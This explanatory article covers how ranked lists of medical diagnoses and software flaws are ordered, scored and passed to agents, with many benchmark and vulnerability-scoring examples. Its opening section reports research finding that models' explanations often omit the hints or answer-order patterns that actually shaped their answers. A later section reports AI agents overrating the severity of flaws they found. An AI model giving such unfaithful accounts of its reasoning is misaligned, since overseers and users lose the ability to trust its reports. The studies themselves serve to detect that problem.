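A model's statement that it put the most likely cause first may be false. The model may have learned from medical texts to put frightening diagnoses near the top, then added a sentence that usually accompanies such lists. Its explanation of how it chose the order would also need checking.

A model's explanation of how it ordered a list may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not reflect what actually determined the order. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample multiple-choice questions with the options rearranged so that the correct answer always came first. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons instead.

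Later models that reason at length before answering had a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. Among the cases where a model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning in 25% and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may explain their answers more or less faithfully, and neither study tested lists of diagnoses. But the method works for any claim about what influenced an answer, because the researchers changed one thing and compared the model's behavior with its explanation.

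A researcher can test a stated ordering principle by changing only an item's probability, or only its severity, and checking whether its rank changes as it should under that principle. The table shows the predictions for dissection in the chest-pain example.

| Change | Probability order | Severity order | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability rises from 4% to 10%, and reflux falls to 46% | Rises from fifth to fourth | Stays first | Rises from second to first |
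| Risk if present falls from 50% to 8% | Stays fifth | Falls from first to third | Falls from second to third |

If a model's stated order is likelihood but dissection moves when only the risk changes, severity is affecting the order. The researcher can't use these two changes to tell expected-harm order from actionability order, because dissection would have the same place in both. The researcher would also need to change the share of harm that prompt treatment can prevent. If prompt treatment prevented 5% of the harm from dissection instead of 30%, dissection would fall from second to third in actionability order but stay second in expected-harm order.

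Models have learned from training that dissection is deadly, so their ordering may not reflect a case description that puts the risk at 8%. Using invented diseases or machine faults avoids this problem. The researcher should also vary the order in which the prompt mentions the causes and run each version many times, because identical prompts can produce different orders. Suppose a model labels its lists as ordered by probability, and it puts dissection above embolism in 10 of 100 runs when the risk is low and in 60 of 100 when it is high. Random variation is very unlikely to explain that difference.

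A test with explicit numbers shows whether the model can follow a rule when someone supplies the estimates. In an ordinary conversation, the model has to make the estimates itself, and severity could influence them. A model might give dissection a probability of 15%, which is too high, because dissection is dangerous, and then correctly sort its list by probability. Researchers can check for this by asking for the probabilities in two versions of a case that differ only in severity. If the model gives higher probabilities in the more severe version, severity is affecting its estimates.

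Developers can make the stated order reliable by having the model estimate probability and severity separately and using ordinary software to sort the results. A list labeled "most likely first" will then always be sorted by the model's probability estimates, though the order can still be wrong for the patient if those estimates are wrong.

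## Lists that software agents produce or act on

A person who reads "most likely first" above a list of causes can take the order into account. A program that extracts only the first item, or only the diagnosis codes, discards that label along with every other caveat. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) may process the label, but it will still follow the order if its instructions are to deal with the top item first. In both cases, the ranking determines which item gets attention, and often nobody looks at the rest.

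### An insurer's rule and the chest-pain patient

In the example from Humpherys and Jones, the insurer pays for the chest-pain patient's scan if the risk is at least 2%. Its software denies the scan if it receives only the code for reflux (a risk of 0.1%), but approves the scan if it receives all five causes with their probabilities (5.57%). The doctor's office could instead submit the code for unspecified chest pain, which doesn't attribute the pain to a harmless cause, but no diagnosis code can convey a risk of 5.57%.

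A partial list can be just as misleading. Suppose the request contains only reflux and muscle pain, with a combined probability of 70%. If the software rescales their probabilities to total 100%, it treats the serious causes as impossible and again calculates 0.1%. If the office had listed only the three serious causes, the same software would have calculated about 18%. The outcome would depend on which codes someone chose to enter, and Humpherys and Jones point out that this person doesn't bear the medical consequences.

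The software can avoid both errors if the request also states that 30% of the probability is unlisted. The two listed causes contribute 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.0007 to the risk. If the unlisted causes have risks between 10% and 50%, the total risk is between 0.0007 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 3.1% and 0.0007 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 15.1%. Both figures are above 2%, so the insurer can approve the scan without knowing what the other causes are. This works only if someone knows how dangerous the unlisted causes could be. If they could all be as mild as reflux, the lower limit would be 0.1%, and the software would have to ask for more information.

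An insurer can measure how often the shortcut changes a decision by applying both rules to the same requests and counting the disagreements. Humpherys and Jones recommend reporting the two kinds of disagreement separately, since denying a scan that the full list would support is a different problem from approving one it wouldn't. The insurer doesn't need to know what later happened to the patients to make this count, but without that information it can't tell which decision was right.

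### Three orders for software flaws

Software security uses all three orders. Organizations learn of far more flaws than they can fix at once, so they use programs to sort the flaws. Each publicly disclosed flaw gets an identifier called a CVE, and several systems then score or classify the flaw.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) ranks software flaws by severity, scoring each from 0 to 10 based on properties such as how an attacker can reach it and how much damage a successful attack would do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) ranks them by probability, with a daily estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. The catalog is incomplete. *GitHub Engagement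 Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) describes a larger list of 4,599 exploited flaws kept by the security company VulnCheck.

*Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization* (SSVC) comes closest to ordering by actionability. Its users answer a series of questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw and how much the affected system matters to the organization's work. The answers determine a category of action, from routine monitoring to an immediate fix, so two organizations can sensibly put the same flaw in different categories. Answering the questions takes work that language models may not be ready to do. *FORGE* (2026) cites a test in which the models' answers were consistently too high and agreed poorly with experts' answers.

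In June 2026, CISA adopted a similar approach for US civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a compulsory directive, sets the deadline for fixing a flaw with four questions:

- Can the public internet reach the affected machine?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

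CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out which of its machines are exposed. The security company Tenable explains that the 16 possible combinations of answers lead to five levels of urgency. A flaw that is in the catalog and gives total control has the shortest deadline, three days, and the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. The lowest-risk flaws can wait until the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. None of the four questions covers how well the fix works or what it might break, so the deadlines only approximate an ordering by actionability.

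Three invented flaws show how the schemes can disagree.

| Flaw in | CVSS | EPSS | In KEV? | Exposed? | Automatable? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File server | 9.8 | 0.02 | No | Yes | Yes | Total |
| Document viewer | 5.4 | 0.40 | No | No | No | Partial |
| Remote-access gateway | 8.8 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes | No | Total |

| Scheme | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS (severity) | File server | Gateway | Document viewer |
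| EPSS (probability) | Document viewer | Gateway | File server |
| KEV (known attacks) | Gateway | File server and document viewer (tied) | |
| CISA's directive (action) | Gateway | File server | Document viewer |

The document viewer comes first by probability but last under the directive, where its fix can wait for the next upgrade. The attack is likely, but it would gain the attacker little and can't reach this machine directly from the internet. SSVC would also put the gateway high because attackers are already exploiting the flaw, but the category would depend on how important the gateway is to the organization. An agent told to "fix the top item" would start on a different flaw under each of CVSS, EPSS and the directive.

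### Which order catches more of the flaws that attackers use?

Security researchers compare these schemes using three measures. *Effort* is the share of all flaws that a rule selects for fixing, *coverage* is the share of exploited flaws that it selects, and *efficiency* is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. Coverage and efficiency are the same as recall and precision in machine learning.

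A common rule is to fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that following this rule means fixing 50.7% of all flaws, including 74.6% of those that attackers exploit, and that about 6% of the fixed flaws are exploited. An EPSS cutoff that covers roughly the same share of exploited flaws means fixing 6% of all flaws, and 47% of the fixed flaws are exploited. For every 1,000 flaws, an organization would fix about 507 with the first rule and 60 with the second, and each set would include about 30 that attackers exploited in the following month.

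Empirical Security's staff develop EPSS and measured its success with the same kind of attack data they collect to build it. EPSS had a smaller advantage in a more independent test. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed each flaw's scores from 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% by each system. They removed flaws already in the KEV catalog, then checked which of the others CISA added over the next 180 days.

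| Flaws published | Selected by each system | Later added to KEV | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January 1 to March 31, 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

In the 2025 group, EPSS caught three times as many flaws, but fewer than 1% of its selections later entered the catalog. That is far below 47%, largely because the two tests measure different things. Empirical Security counted any recorded attack and included flaws that attackers were already using, which are easier to predict. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested whether a score can identify the next addition to an official list. Both systems missed the same 21 of the 40 flaws in 2025 and the same 6 of the 11 in early 2026.

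The CVSS result also depended on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. CVSS calculates its scores from a small set of graded answers, so many flaws get the same score. In 2025, flaws with a score of 9.8 took 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, and more flaws had that score than could fit. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave the places to those published earliest. The best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised the number caught from 5 to 9, still well below 16. In early 2026, different choices could have given CVSS anywhere from 1 to 5, so the comparison with EPSS's 3 shows very little. An organization that ranks flaws by CVSS score may in practice be working through them in order of publication date.

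EPSS has weaknesses too. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in the KEV catalog ever had an EPSS score above 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score before then. The missing scores are a problem for any automatic queue. Low scores matter less, because a flaw can be worth fixing even if its probability of exploitation is far below one half, and a low score can still rank high. In one of Martinuz and Ceravolo's cases, a score of 0.035 put a flaw in the top 5%.

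Martinuz and Ceravolo tested version 4 of EPSS, which version 5 has since replaced. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure of how well a system ranks exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for random guessing.

Organizations can also combine the schemes. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) selects flaws that are in the KEV catalog or have an EPSS score of at least 0.088, then keeps only those with high CVSS scores. This covered 85.6% of exploited flaws with 9.1% efficiency. The method filters first by probability and then by severity, so it doesn't need to multiply a probability by a CVSS score, which is a grade rather than a quantity of harm.

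### How well do AI agents rate the flaws they find?

AI agents now produce many of the lists that these schemes sort. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's agents search a software project. A model first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw, and agents start with the files rated 5. At the end, another agent checks whether each reported flaw is real and important enough to pass on. The agents therefore search in order of probability and consider severity only when they filter the results.

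By April 2026, expert contractors for Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported less favorable results for 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws but that only 62.4% were real flaws of high or critical severity, so about three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated.

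The people who maintain the software disagreed more. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* examines 27 findings with CVE identifiers. The model overstated the severity of 13 and understated one, and only one of its eight "critical" ratings held up.

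One of those eight was a flaw in Temporal, a program for running business processes. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The model rated another flaw, in the storage software MinIO, as critical, while an outside security firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium. Severity depends on how people install and protect the software, and much of that information isn't in the source code. Maintainers know more about it, but they may rate flaws in their own software leniently.

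Selection explains part of the gap. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or high, so maintainers receive a disproportionate number that the model overrated. Even a rater whose errors balanced out overall would seem to exaggerate if people checked only its highest ratings. Anyone who works from the top of a list should therefore expect the first items to be somewhat less serious than their scores suggest. A list where nine in ten items are "high" or "critical" has the same defect as a CVSS list full of 9.8s, because the ratings don't help anyone decide which to fix first.

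### When findings outnumber the people who can fix them

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the possible flaws its models find in open-source software. The count had reached 37,966 by November 2. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly without outside review, and 629 flaws had a fix. Nobody outside the company had reviewed or received the remaining 28,000 or so, whose low rank has so far meant no action.

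The quality of AI-generated vulnerability reports has changed quickly. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying for reports in early 2026, after the share confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By April the share was back to around 16%, according to Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) in *Copilot or Culprit?*. In an October talk, curl's lead developer described a new problem, which was the large number of good reports. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours or days to assess, and that better reports take longer. He says AI is "great at finding bugs" but still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security.

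Liu and colleagues also studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among the AI reports that maintainers ruled on, the valid share rose by about 5 percentage points a quarter. Reports of bugs that AI had discovered received 0.93 fewer actions from maintainers, such as testing the bug or reviewing a fix, than other reports from the same project and quarter. Reports of bugs that people had found and then described with AI's help received 0.46 more. Maintainers apparently use a report's origin to decide what to examine, regardless of its stated severity.

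The odds that a report was valid were 2.25 times as high if AI had helped to reproduce the bug. AI help with writing the report made no such difference. But maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated demonstrations they evaluated, compared with 5.1% of others. Before submitting its findings, an agent could run each demonstration and put the findings whose demonstrations work at the top. If findings are ranked by expected benefit divided by checking time, one that a maintainer can confirm in ten minutes may belong above a somewhat more severe one that takes a day.

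The organizations that install the fixes are also short of people. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. They also describe a week of outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and other organizations, which suggested that hurried fixes were causing failures. If so, working quickly through a severity list can cause outages that the list doesn't account for.

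Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports VulnCheck's July figure that attackers had exploited 1% of the flaws found by AI. This low rate supports ranking most of these flaws below those that attackers are already using. It is weaker evidence that they are harmless, because many were new and defenders who find a flaw first often fix it before attackers know about it.

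### Do agents favor particular positions?

The order of a list can also affect an AI agent's choice when the order has no meaning. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed AI shopping agents eight products in two rows of four, randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Their estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an agent with no preference for any position. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the top-left product 11% of the time and the one to its right 27% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash would most often choose the third product in the top row, at 20%.

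Position still strongly affected the agents' choices when they received the products as a plain ranked list of data with no images, and telling an agent to ignore position barely helped. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its bias from the bottom row to the top. A developer who arranges a list to suit one version may therefore need to rearrange it after the next update.

Newer experiments also find these effects, but their size varies greatly with the model and the task.

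| Study | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Advertising to Agents* (2026) | Two tools with identical descriptions | Two small GPT models chose the first 72 percentage points more often than the second; Claude favored the second |
| *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) | Products in an online shop | Agents chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else favored either one |
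| *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) | Which of two qualities to improve | Swapping the options changed 18.8% of GPT-5.6-Terra's clear choices and 46.2% of Claude-Sonnet-5's |
| *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) | Five responses to a crisis or policy question | The first option got 22.1% of Claude's choices, 21.2% of Gemini's and 18.2% of GPT's, where 20% would be even |

Longer lists may increase position bias. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' answers shifted toward earlier positions as the number of options grew. The shift persisted when the researchers numbered the options in reverse, so the models were responding to an option's position rather than its low number. However, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most models showed little position bias with a display of 48 songs, and that people showed more.

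Order seems to matter most when the items are hard to tell apart, because an agent that can recognize the right item will usually find it anywhere in a short list. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) tested agents on tasks where one item in a tool's output was correct. A better sorting method raised the share of tasks in which that item came first by 10.8 percentage points, but it didn't significantly change the agents' accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 94.0% of the time with the original order and 93.8% with the better one.

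Near-ties are common in lists of risks. Coronary syndrome and dissection have similar expected harm in the chest-pain example, and hundreds of flaws share a CVSS score of 9.8. When items are this close, an agent could pick one because of its position in the list. A developer can test for this by running the same choice with the items in several orders. If the choice changes, the agent should treat the items as tied and use a fixed rule or a person's judgment to break the tie.

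### What to pass on with a list

Humpherys and Jones recommend that a diagnostic tool pass on all its probabilities, the propagated risk, or a partial list with the omitted probability, and never rescale a partial list. The propagated risk may be enough if the next program will make only one known decision. For example, the insurer needs only the propagated risk of 5.57% to apply its 2% threshold. But a hospital program choosing which scan to book also needs the possible causes, so the full list is safer when later uses are uncertain.

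The record should also give its date and the source of each score, because both can affect the order. Martinuz and Ceravolo followed a flaw published on December 19, 2025. After a week it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS score of 0.035, both in the top 5% for their systems. After 30 days, a rating of 8.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database had replaced the first CVSS score, which took the flaw out of the CVSS top 5%, while its EPSS score had risen to 0.638. CISA added it to the KEV catalog in March. An agent working from an undated copy of either score could have treated the flaw very differently depending on when the score was copied. Anthropic's public record of its findings makes the source of each rating clear by listing those from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer separately.

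For the insurance request that names only two causes, a sufficient record could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordering principle | Most likely first |
| Listed causes and probabilities | Reflux 0.52, muscle pain 0.18 |
| Severity | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days under usual care: 0.001 for each listed cause |
| Omitted probability | 0.30 |
| Severity of omitted causes | Between 0.10 and 0.50 |
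| Rule for ties | Mark as tied |
| Source and date | Version of the model and of the risk table, and the time of the estimate |

A program can calculate the range of 3.1% to 15.1% from these fields and re-sort the listed causes if its task requires a different order. It should reject a record with no value for omitted probability rather than assume it is zero.

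## Measuring the quality of a ranked list

A list with a clear label and a complete record can still be poor. A developer needs a score to compare two advisers or two versions of one adviser, and the usual scores depend only on where the correct answer appears in the list.

### Scores that reward probability order

Top-k accuracy measures only whether the correct answer is among the first k items. *Mean reciprocal rank* also accounts for the answer's position. Each case scores 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third), or 0 if the answer is missing, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all cases.

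Suppose 1,000 patients have the same symptoms and probabilities as the chest-pain patient, and an adviser gives them all the same list. Reflux is the true cause for 520 of them, muscle pain for 180, coronary syndrome for 180, embolism for 80 and dissection for 40. When reflux and muscle pain tie, reflux goes first.

| Order of the list | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
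| Probability | 52% | 88% | 0.70 |
| Expected harm | 18% | 30% | 0.39 |
| Severity | 4% | 30% | 0.32 |

No order can beat probability order on these scores. Top-k accuracy is the sum of the first k probabilities, which is largest when the k likeliest items come first. For mean reciprocal rank, take two neighbors at positions j and j + 1, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Putting the first one ahead instead of the second changes the average by

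(p₁ − p₂) × (1/j − 1/(j + 1)),

which is positive whenever p₁ is larger. Training a model to raise either score therefore pushes it toward probability order, whatever job its lists have to do.

Neither score uses the risk column of the chest-pain table. A list that leaves out dissection loses four percentage points of accuracy, the same as it would lose by leaving out a harmless cause with a 4% probability.

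Both scores also depend on what counts as a correct answer. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test built from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain. It took 94 different diagnoses to cover half of the visits, and the most common, at 7.4%, was just "chest pain". The models answer in free text, so another model judges whether two names refer to the same disease. At first this judge scored answers 0.32 points lower than a clinician did on a five-point scale. Adjusting its instructions to match the clinician's ratings cut the gap to 0.03.

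Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, object that top-k accuracy treats all wrong answers as equally wrong. They give partial credit to answers that are close to the correct diagnosis in ICD-10, an international classification that sorts diseases into chapters, sections, categories and subcategories. This reordered the 22 models they tested, moving one from 20th place to second. But diseases that are close in the classification can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Angina and heart attack share a chapter and a section, so "angina" as the only answer for a patient with a heart attack earns half of the credit, even though a heart attack needs emergency treatment and stable angina can often wait for an appointment.

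### What a short list covers

A developer can measure stakes by calculating the share of expected harm that comes from the causes on the list. In the chest-pain example, this is the summed expected harm of the items shown divided by the total of 0.0557. The last column below gives the same share for preventable harm, using the invented treatment effects used for the actionability order.

| Three causes shown | Cases where the true cause is on the list | Share of expected deaths and arrests | Share of preventable deaths and arrests |
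|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux, muscle pain, coronary syndrome | 88% | 50% | 29% |
| Reflux, coronary syndrome, dissection | 74% | 85% | 61% |
| Coronary syndrome, embolism, dissection | 30% | 99% | 100% |

Replacing muscle pain with dissection on the list removes the true cause for 180 of the 1,000 patients and adds it for 40. It also adds the cause of about 20 of the 56 expected deaths or cardiac arrests. Naming a cause doesn't prevent the death, so these shares measure only how much of the harm the reader has a chance to act on.

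A developer could combine the first two columns into one score by giving the true-cause column a weight of w and the expected-harm column a weight of 1 − w. Of these lists, the one with the three dangerous causes then scores highest if w is below 0.23. The list of reflux, muscle pain and coronary syndrome scores highest if w is above 0.72, and the mixed list scores highest in between. Patient data can't determine w, because it expresses how many correct explanations a reader should give up to see one more danger. The value should be low for someone deciding whether to stay at home with chest pain, but it can be high for a doctor writing up a patient whose tests have already ruled out the emergencies.

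Length matters as well, since a list of all five causes scores 100% in every column. Coverage measures therefore have to fix the number of items or penalize extra ones. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) does both. If the reference answer contains N diagnoses, only the model's N best matches earn points, and the model loses a point for each item beyond 10 or 2N, whichever is larger. With five reference diagnoses, a model can still make ten guesses without penalty and have its best five counted.

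### Counting missed dangers

The most direct measure of safety is recall of must-not-miss conditions, which is the share of patients with such a condition whose list includes it. In the example, 300 of the 1,000 patients have a dangerous cause. A list of the three most probable causes includes it for 180 of them, a recall of 60%, while a list of the three most severe causes includes it for all 300.

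An adviser can also get perfect recall by listing every emergency for every patient. Recall covers only people who are seriously ill, so false alarms for everyone else don't lower the score.

Wu and colleagues' test has a similar weakness. Their *dangerous-miss rate* covers patients with a heart attack, embolism, dissection, collapsed lung or fluid pressing on the heart. An answer counts as a miss if the judge gives it one or two points out of five, but naming the condition as a secondary diagnosis earns three. Adding all five conditions to every answer could therefore bring the rate close to zero. Wu and colleagues also report accuracy, which requires the right primary diagnosis, and the cost of the tests ordered. Models can rank differently on these measures. The model with the best average score missed 42 of 139 dangerous cases, while one with a slightly lower score missed 34, though a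 difference that small could be chance.

Much of the work on severity scoring uses *DDXPlus* (2022), a public dataset of about 1.3 million synthetic patients with 49 possible conditions. Each patient has a true condition and a reference differential with probabilities, and each condition has a severity rating from 1 (gravest) to 5. *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* uses it to measure two rates. The *rule-in rate* is the share of severe conditions in the reference differential that the program also lists, and the *rule-out rate* is the share of all other severe conditions that it leaves out. The score is their harmonic mean:

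2 × rule-in × rule-out / (rule-in + rule-out)

Suppose there are 20 severe conditions and three belong in the differential. A program that lists all 20 scores zero because its rule-out rate is zero. A program that lists none also scores zero, because its rule-in rate is zero. One that lists the right three plus four of the others scores 0.87, and one that lists a single correct condition scores 0.50.

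This score can rank two programs in the opposite order from accuracy. A program trained to name only the true condition had a top-1 accuracy of 98.8% and a harmonic mean of 10.6 out of 100. The same program trained on the full differential had a top-1 accuracy of 69.7% and a harmonic mean of 73.9. But the harmonic mean depends only on which conditions have a probability above 1%, so a program could rank the severe ones in any order without changing it.

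### Weights and charges

Another approach is to penalize some errors more than others. In *Beyond Information Seeking*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give each wrong diagnosis a penalty of 1 + 2w, where w runs from 0 for the mildest conditions in DDXPlus to 1 for the most severe. They trained a small model to choose which questions to ask patients, once with this penalty and once with an equal penalty for all errors. With the severity-based penalty, the model misdiagnosed 29 of 667 patients with severe conditions instead of 46, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher.

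The size of the weights matters. If all three dangerous causes of chest pain have the maximum weight of 3 and the other two have a weight of 1, multiplying by probability gives 0.54 for coronary syndrome, 0.52 for reflux, 0.24 for embolism, 0.18 for muscle pain and 0.12 for dissection. Dissection is still last because the largest possible weight is only three times the smallest, while the risk from dissection is 500 times the risk from reflux.

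Accuracy may not reflect the effect of such weights at all. In *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026), doubling the penalty for omitting severe diseases reduced their share of the weighted omissions by 8.5%, but accuracy was 96.4% either way.

Weights are harder to interpret when they mix probability with severity. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) weights each correct diagnosis by how common and how serious it is, reduces the credit for lower positions, and divides the total by the best achievable one. If a common mild condition and a rare lethal one have the same weight, a model can swap them without changing its score. Developers also can't tell from a low score whether the model misjudged probability or severity.

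A weighted score can reward alarmism if it doesn't penalize false alarms. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of AI triage for Nigerian clinics, gives 1 point for correctly treating a patient on the spot, 2 for a correct same-day referral and 4 for a correct immediate one, then divides the total by the maximum possible. With equal numbers of each kind of patient, referring everyone immediately scores 4/7, or 57%. A program that handled all the milder cases correctly but missed every emergency would score 43%. The benchmark calculates the scores of several such simple policies so that readers can see whether a model beats them.

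Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from a company that makes clinical software, charges for both kinds of error. Missing a serious case costs 7, and a false alarm costs 1. Escalating a serious case but naming the wrong danger also costs 1. Serious and harmless cases have equal weight, and a score of zero corresponds to flagging every patient as a possible heart attack. In the main test, that policy named the wrong danger in 74.4% of serious cases, so its average charge was

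0.5 × 0.744 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.872.

A model with an average charge of c scores 100 × (0.872 − c) / 0.872. A perfect model scores 100, and one that never escalates has an average charge of 3.5 and scores −301.

Flagging everyone scores zero under this rule, but that zero point depends heavily on the penalty for naming the wrong danger. A simple statistical program missed 21.7% of serious cases, raised no false alarms and scored 12.8. Flagging everyone would miss none of those cases but score lower. If there were no penalty for naming the wrong danger, flagging everyone would incur an average penalty of only 0.5, and the same program would score far below zero.

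The 7-to-1 ratio comes from triage research, where the accepted error rates are about 5% of urgent patients rated too low and 35% of others rated too high. Cortico Health Technologies calls the ratio provisional and doesn't present it as a measure of harm. With this ratio, escalating whenever the chance that a case is serious exceeds 1/8, or 12.5%, gives the lowest expected penalty. If "serious" meant that the patient had a dangerous disease, a 4% chance of dissection would not be enough to escalate, even though emergency physicians keep investigating until the risk is below about 1%. MedSafe-Dx avoids this problem by counting a case as serious when a guideline would call for action based on the patient's symptoms and history.

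A count of missed emergencies also treats small and large errors alike. *ELICITED* (2026), another triage test, found that the ranking of models changed with how far below the correct urgency level an answer had to be to count as an error.

### Judging the list by the evidence at the time

All 1,000 chest-pain patients received the same list on the same evidence, so the advice was equally good for each. But when the list is in probability order, a patient who turns out to have reflux adds one point to the reciprocal rank total, while one who turns out to have a dissection adds a fifth of a point. Such luck averages out over 1,000 patients, but a test with 20 varied cases could easily give the worse adviser the higher score.

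Rubrics avoid this by having graders judge the list itself. ClinDEF (Tang et al., December 2025) rewards both ordering by probability and including lethal but treatable conditions. The differential is worth 10 of the consultation's 100 points, and the correctness of the final diagnosis is worth 30. A model that lists three diagnoses but ranks or explains them poorly still gets 8 of the 10 points, while one that omits a critical condition gets 6 or fewer. The order can therefore change the total by only about two points. Five AI models grade each consultation, and the score is the average of the middle three marks. These scores correlated well with the ratings of three human experts (0.80 to 0.87).

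In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (September 2026), Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo judge priority by the evidence available at the time. For each case, clinicians prepare a key of acceptable alternatives and dangerous conditions that could look the same. A model that misses one of these dangerous conditions despite evidence for it gets the lowest of five marks. For the top mark, it must explain which findings favor each diagnosis and give suitable attention to the dangerous conditions and to how plausible each diagnosis was beforehand.

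A list ordered by expected harm for the chest-pain patient could score differently under the two rubrics. It starts with coronary syndrome, which breaks ClinDEF's rule about probability, but it could earn full marks under the newer rubric if the answer key allows that priority.

Jiang and colleagues also propose a separate flag for breaking a safety requirement that the graders set in advance. High marks elsewhere can't cancel this flag, whereas in ClinDEF good history-taking can make up for leaving an emergency off the list. But nobody has yet tested whether different graders would agree when using Jiang and colleagues' rubric. Judging a list by the evidence available at the time also replaces a fact, the patient's eventual diagnosis, with the opinion of whoever writes the answer key.

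### One severity for every patient

MedSafe-Dx shows how a safety score can go wrong. A model reads a family doctor's summary of a synthetic patient from DDXPlus, lists up to five diagnoses with the most likely first, and may flag one as concerning. Only the flag counts toward the safety score, so the model can keep its list in probability order without losing points.

The first version of the benchmark required escalation if any of the patient's top three reference diagnoses had a DDXPlus severity of 1 or 2. Clinicians who reviewed the models' answers noticed that many of those marked as failures looked reasonable, so the developers audited 150 cases. Two AI reviewers, which were not shown the true condition or the benchmark's verdict, judged whether each patient needed escalation. The developers settled 28 disagreements between the reviewers and checked the cited medical literature. In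 the resulting reference, 110 cases needed escalation, 32 needed routine care, and 8 were uncertain.

The benchmark matched the reference in 105 of the 142 decided cases (74%). Its scoring of the models' answers was less reliable. It counted 156 missed emergencies across seven models, but only 89 of those answers (57%) were unsafe according to the reference. Of the 325 answers labeled unsafe in the reference, the benchmark had passed or left unscored 140 (43%).

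Of the 37 disagreements about cases, 25 arose because DDXPlus gives each condition the same severity for every patient. One patient on a blood thinner had anaemia and black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. The benchmark rated the case benign because uncomplicated anaemia is benign. It rated another patient, who had laryngitis, an emergency because the dataset's diagnostic software had listed epiglottitis, a swelling that can block the airway, although the patient had no airway symptoms.

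These errors affected some models more than others. The strongest models lost most of their points for answers that were safe according to the reference, such as flagging dissection when a patient had tearing chest pain. A severity label that doesn't depend on the patient can therefore make a careful model look worse than a careless one. Li and colleagues' weights use the same DDXPlus ratings, and the chest-pain table has the same weakness.

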